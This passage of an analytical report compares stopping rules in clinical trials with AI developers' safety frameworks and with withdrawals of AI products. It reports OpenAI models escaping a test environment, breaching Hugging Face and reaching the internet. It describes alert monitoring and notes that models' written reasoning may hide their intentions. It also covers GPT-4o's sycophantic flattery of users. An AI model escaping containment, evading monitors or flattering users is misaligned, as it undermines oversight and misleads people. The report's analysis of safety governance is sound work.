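Merck's position with Vioxx was very different. The suspected cause of harm was the drug itself, which new packaging could not make safe. Its victims had heart attacks, which are also common among people who have never taken the drug. Johnson & Johnson's speed in 1982 therefore does not show how quickly the company would have stopped selling a product with a flaw it had caused itself.

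In 1986 a woman in New York State died after taking a poisoned Tylenol capsule, despite the new packaging. Johnson & Johnson then permanently stopped selling non-prescription medicines in capsules. Even then, the company had an easy alternative, because it could sell the same drug as a solid, capsule-shaped tablet that was much harder to poison.

### Stops that leave no record

Governments hold inquiries into disasters, but seldom into activities that a firm stopped in time. This creates a selection problem, because recorded cases differ systematically from unrecorded ones. Suppose 1,000 firms each receive a warning. For 100 of them, the danger is real and will cause an accident unless the firm stops. Of these 100 firms, 60% stop at once, and so do 60% of the other 900.

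| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Firm stops | 60 firms, no accident | 540 firms, a needless stop |
| Firm continues | 40 firms, an accident and an inquiry | 360 firms, nothing happens |

Most firms that received a warning stopped immediately. But investigators will study the 40 accidents, where the firm ignored a warning every time, and could easily conclude that firms do not listen. They will also see none of the 540 needless stops, so they may recommend more caution without knowing how many needless stops the existing caution causes. The delayed start-up at the Terra Nova oil field is known mainly because a professional body collected the story.

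Studies of de-escalation have the opposite bias, because all their cases ended in a stop. If every abandoned project had an outside review, the reviews may have caused the abandonment, or they may be just as common among projects that continued. The banking studies are better in this respect, since they cover banks with and without a change of leader. But a banker who writes off a bad loan admits to having risked money, whereas someone who halts a dangerous activity may have to admit to having risked lives.

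Inquiries can show in detail how a particular warning failed to produce a stop, and a mechanism that appears in several industries deserves attention, but inquiries cannot show how often firms stop too late or how much any remedy would improve the chance of stopping in time. Barton and colleagues assigned people to remedies at random, so they could compare the remedies fairly, but only for a hypothetical sale. None of this research measures how often a remedy makes an organisation stop a dangerous activity sooner, or how many needless stops it adds.

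Needless stops are especially hard to count because, once a project stops, there is usually no way to find out whether it would have succeeded. Drummond describes how BP and the entrepreneur Bunker Hunt searched for oil in Libya for seven years without finding any. In 1961 the order came to stop drilling and go home, but the rig superintendent drilled another ten feet for luck and struck one of the world's largest oil fields. If he had obeyed at once, the decision to stop would have looked sensible. Drummond also cites experiments in which people cut their investment in worthwhile projects as the budget ran low, although the amount already spent did not show whether the project was worth finishing.

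A firm can keep better records by logging every serious proposal to stop, including those it rejects, with an estimate of the danger at the time and the eventual outcome. If it stops, it needs to inspect the equipment or finish the test before closing the entry. FirstEnergy discovered the cavity at Davis-Besse only because it examined the reactor during the shutdown.

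## Stopping rules written in advance, and whether they hold

A stopping rule is a condition, written down before the evidence is in, under which an activity must stop. The people who write it don't yet know which result they will be tempted to explain away, and anyone who wants to carry on after the condition is met has to break the rule openly. Medical researchers have used such rules for decades. AI developers began to publish looser versions in 2023 and have since rewritten some of them.

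### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

In a large trial of a new medicine, results arrive over several years while patients are still taking it. The company paying for the trial has a stake in the outcome, and the doctors running it may too. An independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians therefore examines the results at scheduled points called interim looks. The board can see which group of patients is doing better, while the company and the trial's doctors normally cannot. It recommends whether to continue. The company usually makes the final decision, but if it overruled the board, it would have to justify that to regulators.

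The more often a board looks at a trial's results, the more likely it is to see a striking one by chance. Statisticians measure the difference between two groups by z, which is the difference divided by the amount that chance alone would typically produce. In a trial with a single analysis, the usual standard is a z of at least 1.96 in either direction, which a medicine with no effect reaches 5% of the time. If a board applied that standard at five evenly spaced looks, such a medicine would reach it at least once about 14% of the time.

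In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts high and falls as the data accumulate. With K planned looks, the trial stops at look k if z reaches

z(k) = c × √(K/k).

The constant c keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%. For five looks it is about 2.04.

Suppose a trial gives a new drug to one group and a placebo to another of equal size, and the board checks the results after every 20 heart attacks, up to 100. If the drug has no effect, each heart attack is equally likely to occur in either group, and z is roughly the difference between the two groups' counts divided by the square root of their total.

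| Look | Heart attacks so far | z needed to stop | Smallest imbalance that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.56 | None; even 20 to 0 falls short |
| 2 | 40 | 3.23 | 31 to 9 |
| 3 | 60 | 2.63 | 41 to 19 |
| 4 | 80 | 2.28 | 51 to 29 |
| 5 | 100 | 2.04 | 61 to 39 |

The rule requires a gap of 22 heart attacks to stop the trial at any look after the first, so a small early sample has to be far more lopsided than a large late one. If 39 heart attacks have occurred on the placebo and 21 on the drug by the third look, z is 2.32, which is enough to pass the ordinary test. A company eager to sell the drug could argue that it has proved its case. But the gap is only 18, and the threshold was set before the first patient enrolled, so the trial continues.

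Boards often use a looser boundary for harm than the one in the table, which would require them to continue even if all of the first 20 heart attacks were in patients on the new drug. A common alternative requires the same z at every look, about 2.41 for five looks. Under it, the board would stop the trial if 16 of those 20 patients were on the new drug. If the drug were harmless, about one trial in 40 would still cross this boundary for harm.

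It makes sense to require less evidence to stop a trial for harm than to stop it for benefit. Doctors will prescribe a drug to future patients because of a claimed benefit, so the claim needs strong proof. To stop for harm, a board needs only enough evidence of harm to make it wrong to keep exposing volunteers. The argument is weaker for a fatal disease with no other treatment, because a needless stop could also lead to deaths.

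Boards treat these boundaries as guidelines and also weigh other evidence. They need some freedom because a rule covers only the outcomes its writers thought to count. Merck, for example, set up its last Vioxx trial to study the bowel but ended it because of heart attacks and strokes.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Frontier developers that have stopping rules put them in frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an early one, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each. If a model's abilities required safeguards that Anthropic did not have ready, the company would pause training until they were in place. It also committed to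 managing its finances so that it could afford a pause.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause for lack of safeguards if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, the company reasoned that the world ends up less safe if one developer stops while its rivals continue.

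There is a case for changing a promise that has come to look harmful, and Anthropic changed this one in public. But trial researchers who want to alter a stopping rule are supposed to do so before they see the results, and with the agreement of outsiders. Anthropic changed its rule after more than two years of watching its models and its rivals improve. It also cited competitors as the reason. Barkett, Graham and their co-authors proposed a test for telling learning from drift, and under their test a revision prompted by competition is a warning sign. Anthropic's defenders can answer that what competitors will do is relevant to how much harm a pause prevents.

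The new version relies more on published goals with target dates. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed, gives an example. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders to whom the company paid rewards for finding such weaknesses. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic reported success in October 2026. It had not committed to pausing if it missed the goal.

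Anthropic has since moved partly back towards firm rules. In its roadmap of 19 October, it acknowledged that a policy on the speed of development may be needed alongside those against releasing dangerous models, and it planned a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It also adopted a 14-day wait before using newly trained models to help research their successors, as Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A fixed number of days leaves little to interpret, but the company can still repeal the rule.

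### OpenAI's halt clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* still requires the company to "halt further development" if a model reaches the Critical threshold in any of three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, or AI self-improvement. The halt lasts until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

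The clause commits OpenAI to a definite action but is vague about when that action starts and ends. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed the threshold by making a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including test scores. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject. A board committee oversees these decisions. The equivalent in a clinical trial would be for the drug company's own managers to read the results and decide whether they had crossed the boundary.

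Read literally, the word "specified" would let the halt end once OpenAI had written down adequate safeguards, even if it had not yet built them. Another part of the framework mostly rules this out by requiring safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during the development of a Critical model, though OpenAI itself judges what is sufficient.

The clause was tested in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, outside safety experts suggested that the models might already have reached the level at which the framework required a pause (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*). In August OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, another model in development. By then it had paused some training and was continuing other work under stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated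 the model Critical, the first to reach that level. By November the company was releasing GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

These events are compatible with the clause if OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards by the time it resumed each kind of work. An outsider cannot easily check this because the published framework describes safeguards for the lower threshold, High, in some detail but does not yet set the standard for Critical. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. It announced in August that it would revise the document, but its September statement on Astra still linked to the announcement of the April 2025 version, which appears to remain in force.

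OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements, describes treating a model as having crossed a threshold when tests could not rule that out. This shifts the burden of proof from showing that a model is dangerous to showing that it has not crossed the threshold.

### Twelve frameworks compared

OpenAI's instruction to halt is unusually direct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

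Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development. It was also unclear who had the final say or could veto a decision. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. A threshold without a number or an observable condition cannot work like the stopping boundary in a trial, because people can argue about whether they have reached it after they have seen the results.

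Independent oversight was scarce too. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over successive versions without a clear reason.

The scores measure what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. A cautious firm with a thin document would score lower than a reckless one with a polished document. AI risk management is also much younger than the industries that supplied the criteria, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. But they calculated that a company which copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores.

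Several companies measured their risks against those of their competitors, which could let standards slip across the industry. If each new release is allowed to add up to 5% to the risk that existing models pose, the total could be 63% higher after ten releases (1.05^10 − 1), even if every developer keeps to its limit.

### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule for security alerts, adopted in August 2026, is closer to a trial boundary than the halt clause is, because it has a trigger, a deadline and a default. A monitoring system checks models' activity as they work and sends anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators raise a top-priority alert about a likely security violation, the company expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to OpenAI's *Pacing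 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The monitoring covers all RL training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and all of Astra's work with tools.

On the night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers felt they had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. Under OpenAI's rule, by contrast, work stops unless the people who want to continue can prove in time that an alert is false.

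The difference is large when most alerts are hard to classify. Suppose a company receives 100 top-priority alerts, of which ten are real. Within 30 minutes its teams can show that 50 are false and four are real. Of the 46 alerts that remain uncertain, 40 are false and six are real.

| Rule | Needless pauses | Real violations that continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause unless the teams show that the alert is false | 40 | 0 |
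| Continue unless the teams show that the alert is real | 0 | 6 |

The first rule is better if a violation that continues does more than about seven times as much harm as a needless pause (40/6). That is easy to believe when the violation is an attack on another company's computers and the pause is a short one in a single training run.

OpenAI tested the monitoring on a recording of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped from their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Even if the teams had used their full half-hour, the pause would have come well before that breach. However, OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it had already studied. In a new incident in September, a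 model in training reached the internet. The system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so an hour may pass between detection and a pause, and a fast attack could be over by then. The company has since removed the delay for one danger. Work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). IT之家 reported that the control that cuts off a model's output is part of the system that runs the models, so each research team doesn't have to build its own.

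The 30-minute rule still leaves much to judgement. OpenAI sets the sensitivity of the alerts, and can reduce the number of pauses by raising the threshold for top-priority alerts. The teams must decide what counts as conclusive, and whether "the activity" is one run or every run with the same weakness. The research team helps decide, and may also be the team that loses work. In its account of the rule, OpenAI does not say who settles a disagreement between the teams or what conditions must be met before restarting. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the procedure as a call to pause immediately, but OpenAI wrote only that the teams are "expected to" pause.

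The rule also cannot help with behaviour the monitoring misses. Part of the monitoring examines the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune noted research showing that this reasoning does not always reflect why a model acts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance of models learning to hide their intentions in their written reasoning.

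A half-hour pause in one run gives rivals almost no advantage. Developers find it much harder to commit themselves to pauses of months.

### Pausing alone

The competition argument holds that a firm achieves little by stopping if a rival will do the same dangerous thing. Let r be the probability that a rival would cause the same harm anyway. A stop then prevents only the remaining share, 1 − r, and society's threshold for stopping rises from C/L to

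C/((1 − r) × L).

For the invented firm in the earlier examples, the threshold was 50/5,000, or 1%. If r is 0.8, it becomes 50/(0.2 × 5,000), or 5%.

| Probability that a rival causes the harm anyway (r) | Threshold for stopping |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 20% |
| 0.99 | 100% |

The logic is valid, but at high values of r it can justify almost any risk. A firm that revises its estimate from 0.8 to 0.95 quadruples the risk it can accept. Nobody can measure r precisely, and the firm estimating it gains from a high figure, so motivated reasoning can easily bias the estimate. The firm may also count the harm a rival would cause but ignore the benefit the rival would supply. A rival that would cause the same harm would probably supply much of the same benefit, so society would lose less than $50 million when the first firm stopped. If the rival would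 replace 80% of both the harm and the benefit, the loss falls to $10 million and the threshold returns to 1%.

The argument also doesn't help a firm that cares only about what it would have to pay, because a firm that has stopped is not liable for its rival's accident, however likely. If the firm would bear a tenth of the harm, its threshold stays at 10% unless losing customers to the rival adds to the cost of stopping.

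If several firms each accept the argument, they can end up worse off together. Suppose two firms are planning the same dangerous activity, each would lose $50 million by stopping, and the probability of a $5 billion accident is 3%. With r at 0.8, a firm that stops alone prevents $30 million of expected harm at a cost of $50 million, so both continue. If both stopped, they would prevent $150 million of expected harm at a cost of $100 million. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the AI industry in these terms. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing development, arguing that no single company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". In June 2026, a little over three months after dropping its own commitment, Anthropic called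 for a globally coordinated way to pause.

A pause may also change r by changing what rivals do. If stopping persuades enough rivals to hold back that r falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the threshold falls from 5% to 2.5%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that setting an example can influence rivals in this way. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He uses this to defend building AI carefully, but he still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

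The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races to set an example also makes its rivals race. On this view, a developer's decision to continue is partly why r is high. He also pointed out that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example without leading, which weakens the case for staying at the front.

There is little evidence yet on how much one company's pause influences another. OpenAI paused some work in August 2026, days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic delayed its next model in November, but a delay three months later does not show that OpenAI's example persuaded it.

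Pausing alone may cost companies less than they fear. Amodei described Anthropic's delays as costly, but the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). A single share price movement is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else or expecting a longer delay.

OpenAI's framework includes a version of the competition argument. If a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its requirements, but only if it rigorously confirms what the rival has done and judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. These conditions make the argument harder to abuse because OpenAI must show that a rival has already acted, rather than predict that one will.

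### What a pause means for employees

Rivals can also gain from a pause by hiring the people it leaves idle. A forum post, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, argues that the researchers who make models more capable have high status and rare skills, and could threaten to leave together if their employer stopped their work. Their departure would raise the cost of pausing and make a rival more likely to reach the same danger. If the departure raised the invented firm's cost from $50 million to $60 million and r from 0.8 to 0.85, the threshold would rise from 5% to 8%.

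Many employees also own shares in the company, so they may lose money if a pause lowers its value. One reply to the post suggested paying staff mainly in money that would keep its value through a pause. The post recommends early warning, a plan for who does what, and paid leave for those who object. Another suggestion was to assign each employee a "pause role" on a safety project in advance. A sceptic replied that software companies reorganise their teams all the time, that people who maintain servers or clean data could carry on much as before, and that only a fairly small number of researchers would need new work.

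Staff can also push for a pause. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, told Axios that the company would have lost even more researchers without its August pause. A developer therefore risks losing people whether or not it pauses, and which choice would lose more depends partly on whom it has hired.

If managers decide in advance what everyone would do during a pause, they will also find it harder to argue on the day that stopping is impractical.

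### What the law adds

A company can change the voluntary rules it wrote, but the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission some power to stop a model. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, 3% is $300 million, six times what the invented firm would lose by stopping. These powers are strongest once a model is on the European market and are less suited to halting a training run in California.

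California's law, SB-53, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework that also covers their internal use of models, and it allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small compared with the sums at stake. If the invented firm were certain to pay $1 million for continuing, its own threshold for stopping would fall only from 10% to 9.8%, because the fine is a fiftieth of the cost of stopping. Publicity or a lawsuit might cost the firm more than the fine.

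A law of this kind can also discourage clear promises, because a commitment to halt development at a stated threshold is much easier to break than a statement that a company "may consider" a pause. OpenAI has designated its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the California law, but the halt clause is in the other document. The designated framework bars deployment when the remaining risk is unacceptable and allows continued development when the risk is acceptable, but its rules on mitigation don't require OpenAI to halt development when the risk is unacceptable. This probably makes the halt clause harder for California to enforce.

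SB-53 gives officials no equivalent of the FDA's power to impose a clinical hold on a drug trial. In August 2026 members of Congress were working to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). In June Amodei argued for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). By November he was proposing legal limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves.

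A developer that sincerely believes the competition argument has good reason to support such laws, because a rule that binds its rivals lowers r. But a law only affects the rivals it can reach, so an American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue unless their own government passed a similar one.

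## AI products withdrawn or restricted after release

Frontier safety frameworks mostly deal with rare, extreme dangers such as help with biological weapons. The AI products that companies have withdrawn or restricted after release caused harm of a more ordinary kind. A driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian, a chatbot encouraged rash decisions, families blamed AI characters for harming their children, and an image tool undressed real people in photographs.

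### Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The law firm Quinn Emanuel later investigated what Cruise had told the authorities, and Cruise filed the firm's report with the state's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024).

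At 3.45 a.m. a senior engineer told colleagues in an online channel that the Cruise car had moved with the woman beneath it. At 6 a.m. more than 100 people attended a meeting where this was discussed. But the executives were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. To correct these reports, staff showed reporters a video that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman. They kept telling reporters into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, although senior communications staff knew by then that it had moved again.

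The same day, engineers and safety staff asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a quick software fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and his chief operating officer decided that the evidence did not justify grounding the cars, given their overall record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case".

The accident was the first in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. One injury in that distance is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about one per million miles. More importantly, the engineers were worried about what a car would do after hitting a pedestrian, and the record covered only how rarely that happened. The software had mistaken the impact for a sideways collision, and could easily have done so again. It allowed a car to travel up to 100 feet to find a safe place to stop, so the next car might have dragged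 its victim five times as far as this one did.

Cruise also met its regulators that day. While preparing to brief the federal road-safety agency, staff noted that the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and then wait for questions. They took the same approach with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's permit. According to Cruise employees, a poor internet connection interrupted the video in both meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging, and the officials did not ask about it. That afternoon, Cruise played the video without interruption to the city's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the second movement and asked about it repeatedly.

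The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose the dragging. Within three days Cruise had also halted its driverless cars everywhere else, presenting this as a way to "rebuild public trust" (Fortune, 2023). By 2 November it had developed software that would have kept the car still. The grounding the engineers had suggested might therefore have lasted only about a month.

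The delay harmed Cruise much more than that. Vogt and other senior figures left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce, according to Carscoops. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission opened investigations. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise also faced a possible $1.5 million fine over an alleged cover-up and had offered to pay $75,000 instead. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business.

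Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise meant to mislead the regulators, and noted that Cruise had sent the full video to the federal agency within hours. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. But Cruise and General Motors were paying the firm, which did not interview the regulators and could not establish which video the DMV saw. DMV officials said their version ended before the second movement, and one Cruise employee at the meeting agreed. There was also some evidence that two senior employees were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. Even if nobody at Cruise meant to mislead the regulators, the company left them to discover the danger by asking the right question.

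### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably favoured agreeable answers.

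Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

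The trial with users could not settle the question, because people tend to like flattery. Suppose the testers' comments lead a manager to put the probability that an update is harmfully sycophantic at 20%. Suppose also that users approve of 90% of sycophantic updates and 70% of sound ones. After users approve of this one, the probability should be

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) = 24%.

The good result should make the manager slightly more worried.

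OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation) to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore began the withdrawal less than a day after changing the prompt, without waiting to find out whether that partial measure would be enough.

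OpenAI has not said what the episode cost. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block future launches, even when the problems are hard to quantify and the user data look good. That policy would have favoured the testers in April, but managers must still decide how much unease is enough to block a launch.

GPT-4o itself was harder to remove than the update. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it took the older model out of ChatGPT. Many users protested, including some who had come to regard GPT-4o as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. The August removal was a product replacement rather than a response to a new danger, so it was not strictly a stop decision, but it shows how strongly users can resist losing a model they are used to.

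### Character.AI and teenagers

Character.AI lets people create artificial characters and talk to them. Over about a year from late 2024, families filed a growing number of lawsuits against the company claiming that its characters had harmed their children, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Lawsuits don't prove harm, but several similar ones should at least raise a company's estimate of the risk.

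Character.AI first tried to make its product safer for teenagers while still letting them use it. In 2024 it released a separate version for them, according to *Chatbot's 'Very, Very Bold' Move* (2025). On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by 25 November. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) linked the decision to lawsuits and outside pressure. The company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents.

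Character.AI limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit in the weeks before the ban took effect, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. A gradual reduction may be kinder to a teenager who has become attached to a character, but it also prolongs the exposure, though in this case it had a fixed end. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, confirms in its guide to the service that open-ended chat for under-18s ended on 25 November.

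Character.AI limited its losses from the ban by keeping its adult customers and offering teenagers other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

The ban depends on recognising who is under 18. The company said it would combine its own age-estimation model with checks by outside firms, but Bloomberg Government reported doubts about how well this would work. Suppose 100,000 of a service's million users are minors, and the check identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It would miss 10,000 minors and wrongly block 45,000 adults, a third of everyone it blocked. Those adults will complain and may stop paying, while the minors it missed will probably keep quiet, so a company in this position has a commercial reason to loosen the check.

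### Grok's image editing

In late 2025 and early 2026, many users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real people so that they appeared undressed. The tool produced thousands of sexualised images an hour without the subjects' consent, according to researchers cited by Nolan (2026) in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

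X and Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops Grok, restricted the tool in stages. X first blamed users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded such content. Ofcom, the British media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to respond, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 9 January, Grok's image tools on X became available only to paying subscribers.

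X apparently reasoned that people who had given it their card details would be less likely to break the law. Nobody seems to have said how much abuse this would prevent. TechSpot pointed out that anyone could still make such images for free in the separate Grok app, where they were not posted publicly. The restriction also let X charge for a harmful feature. Victims and politicians called the restriction insulting.

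Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. Reuters' *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue* (2026) reports that late on 14 January xAI announced limits on image editing for all users. According to The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use*, X said it had stopped Grok's public account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothes such as bikinis, and had blocked all users from generating such pictures in countries where they are illegal. Paying subscribers could still use Grok to create and edit other images.

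Despite these limits, Reuters found that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when users told it that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. By October 2026 the developer had added further restrictions for British users of the separate app.

Regulators seem to have made X act sooner, since the main restriction came nine days after Ofcom's first contact and two days after it opened its investigation. But several other countries were also investigating, and the British government was considering a ban on X, so it is hard to isolate the effect of any one regulator or government. Formal enforcement has been far slower. A British minister said in January that the investigation must not take "months and months". In October, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but was still deciding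 whether X had broken the law. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in December, almost 11 months after X restricted Grok, and Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed new rules more than enforcement of the existing ones.

### How long each stop took

| Product | First credible warning | Stop or main restriction | Interval | Sources for the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise robotaxis | 3 October 2023, an engineer reports the dragging | 24 October 2023, California suspends the permit | 21 days | Quinn Emanuel |
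| GPT-4o update | Before 24 April 2025, testers are uneasy | 28 April 2025, the rollback begins | More than 4 days | OpenAI |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors | About late 2024, families begin to sue | 25 November 2025, the ban takes effect | About a year | Bloomberg Government; eSafety |
| Grok's image editing | 5 January 2026, Ofcom contacts X | 14 January 2026, xAI restricts editing for all users | 9 days | Crowell & Moring; Reuters |

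The intervals are only roughly comparable because the warnings differ in kind. An engineer's reading of a car's data is much stronger evidence than a tester's feeling that something is off. The nine days for Grok also understate the delay, because users were making abusive images before Ofcom wrote to X.

Cruise could park its cars almost at once, and OpenAI needed a day to restore an old model, so companies spent most of the time shown in the table deciding to stop rather than carrying out the decision. The company whose evidence came from lawsuits, which are slow and easy to dispute, took the longest. OpenAI was the quickest. It could easily restore an old model, and its executives could test the faulty product themselves.

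### Why software can be withdrawn quickly

Withdrawing the update was less disruptive than withdrawing an aircraft or a medicine. A regulator can ground an aircraft within hours, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX, but the airline is then short of aircraft until the maker designs a repair and the regulator approves it. When a medicine is withdrawn, patients have to see a doctor and switch to another, and the maker has to collect its stock from pharmacies. OpenAI controlled every copy of its update, so it could put back the previous week's version without customers having to return anything, and users lost very little. Because stopping did so little harm, OpenAI could reasonably act on weaker evidence than those withdrawals would call for.

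Evidence of harm can also accumulate much faster for an AI product than in a drug trial. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. If a fault seriously harmed one user in a million each week, it would harm about 500 people in the first week, some of whom might complain. In a trial of 2,587 patients, the size of the one that ended sales of Vioxx, there would be about a 0.3% chance of even one such case in a week. This advantage is smaller when users like the harmful behaviour, since people who enjoy flattery have no reason to report it.

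The same reach means that a bad update can harm many people before anyone withdraws it. OpenAI's update went to everyone in two days. Limiting the release to 1% of users for the first week would have exposed about 5 million people instead of 500 million, though this would have helped only if OpenAI had been looking for the right problem.

Withdrawing software doesn't undo harm already done. X could limit Grok's editing tool but could not recover every copy of the images people had made with it. OpenAI could not take back advice that somebody had already followed.

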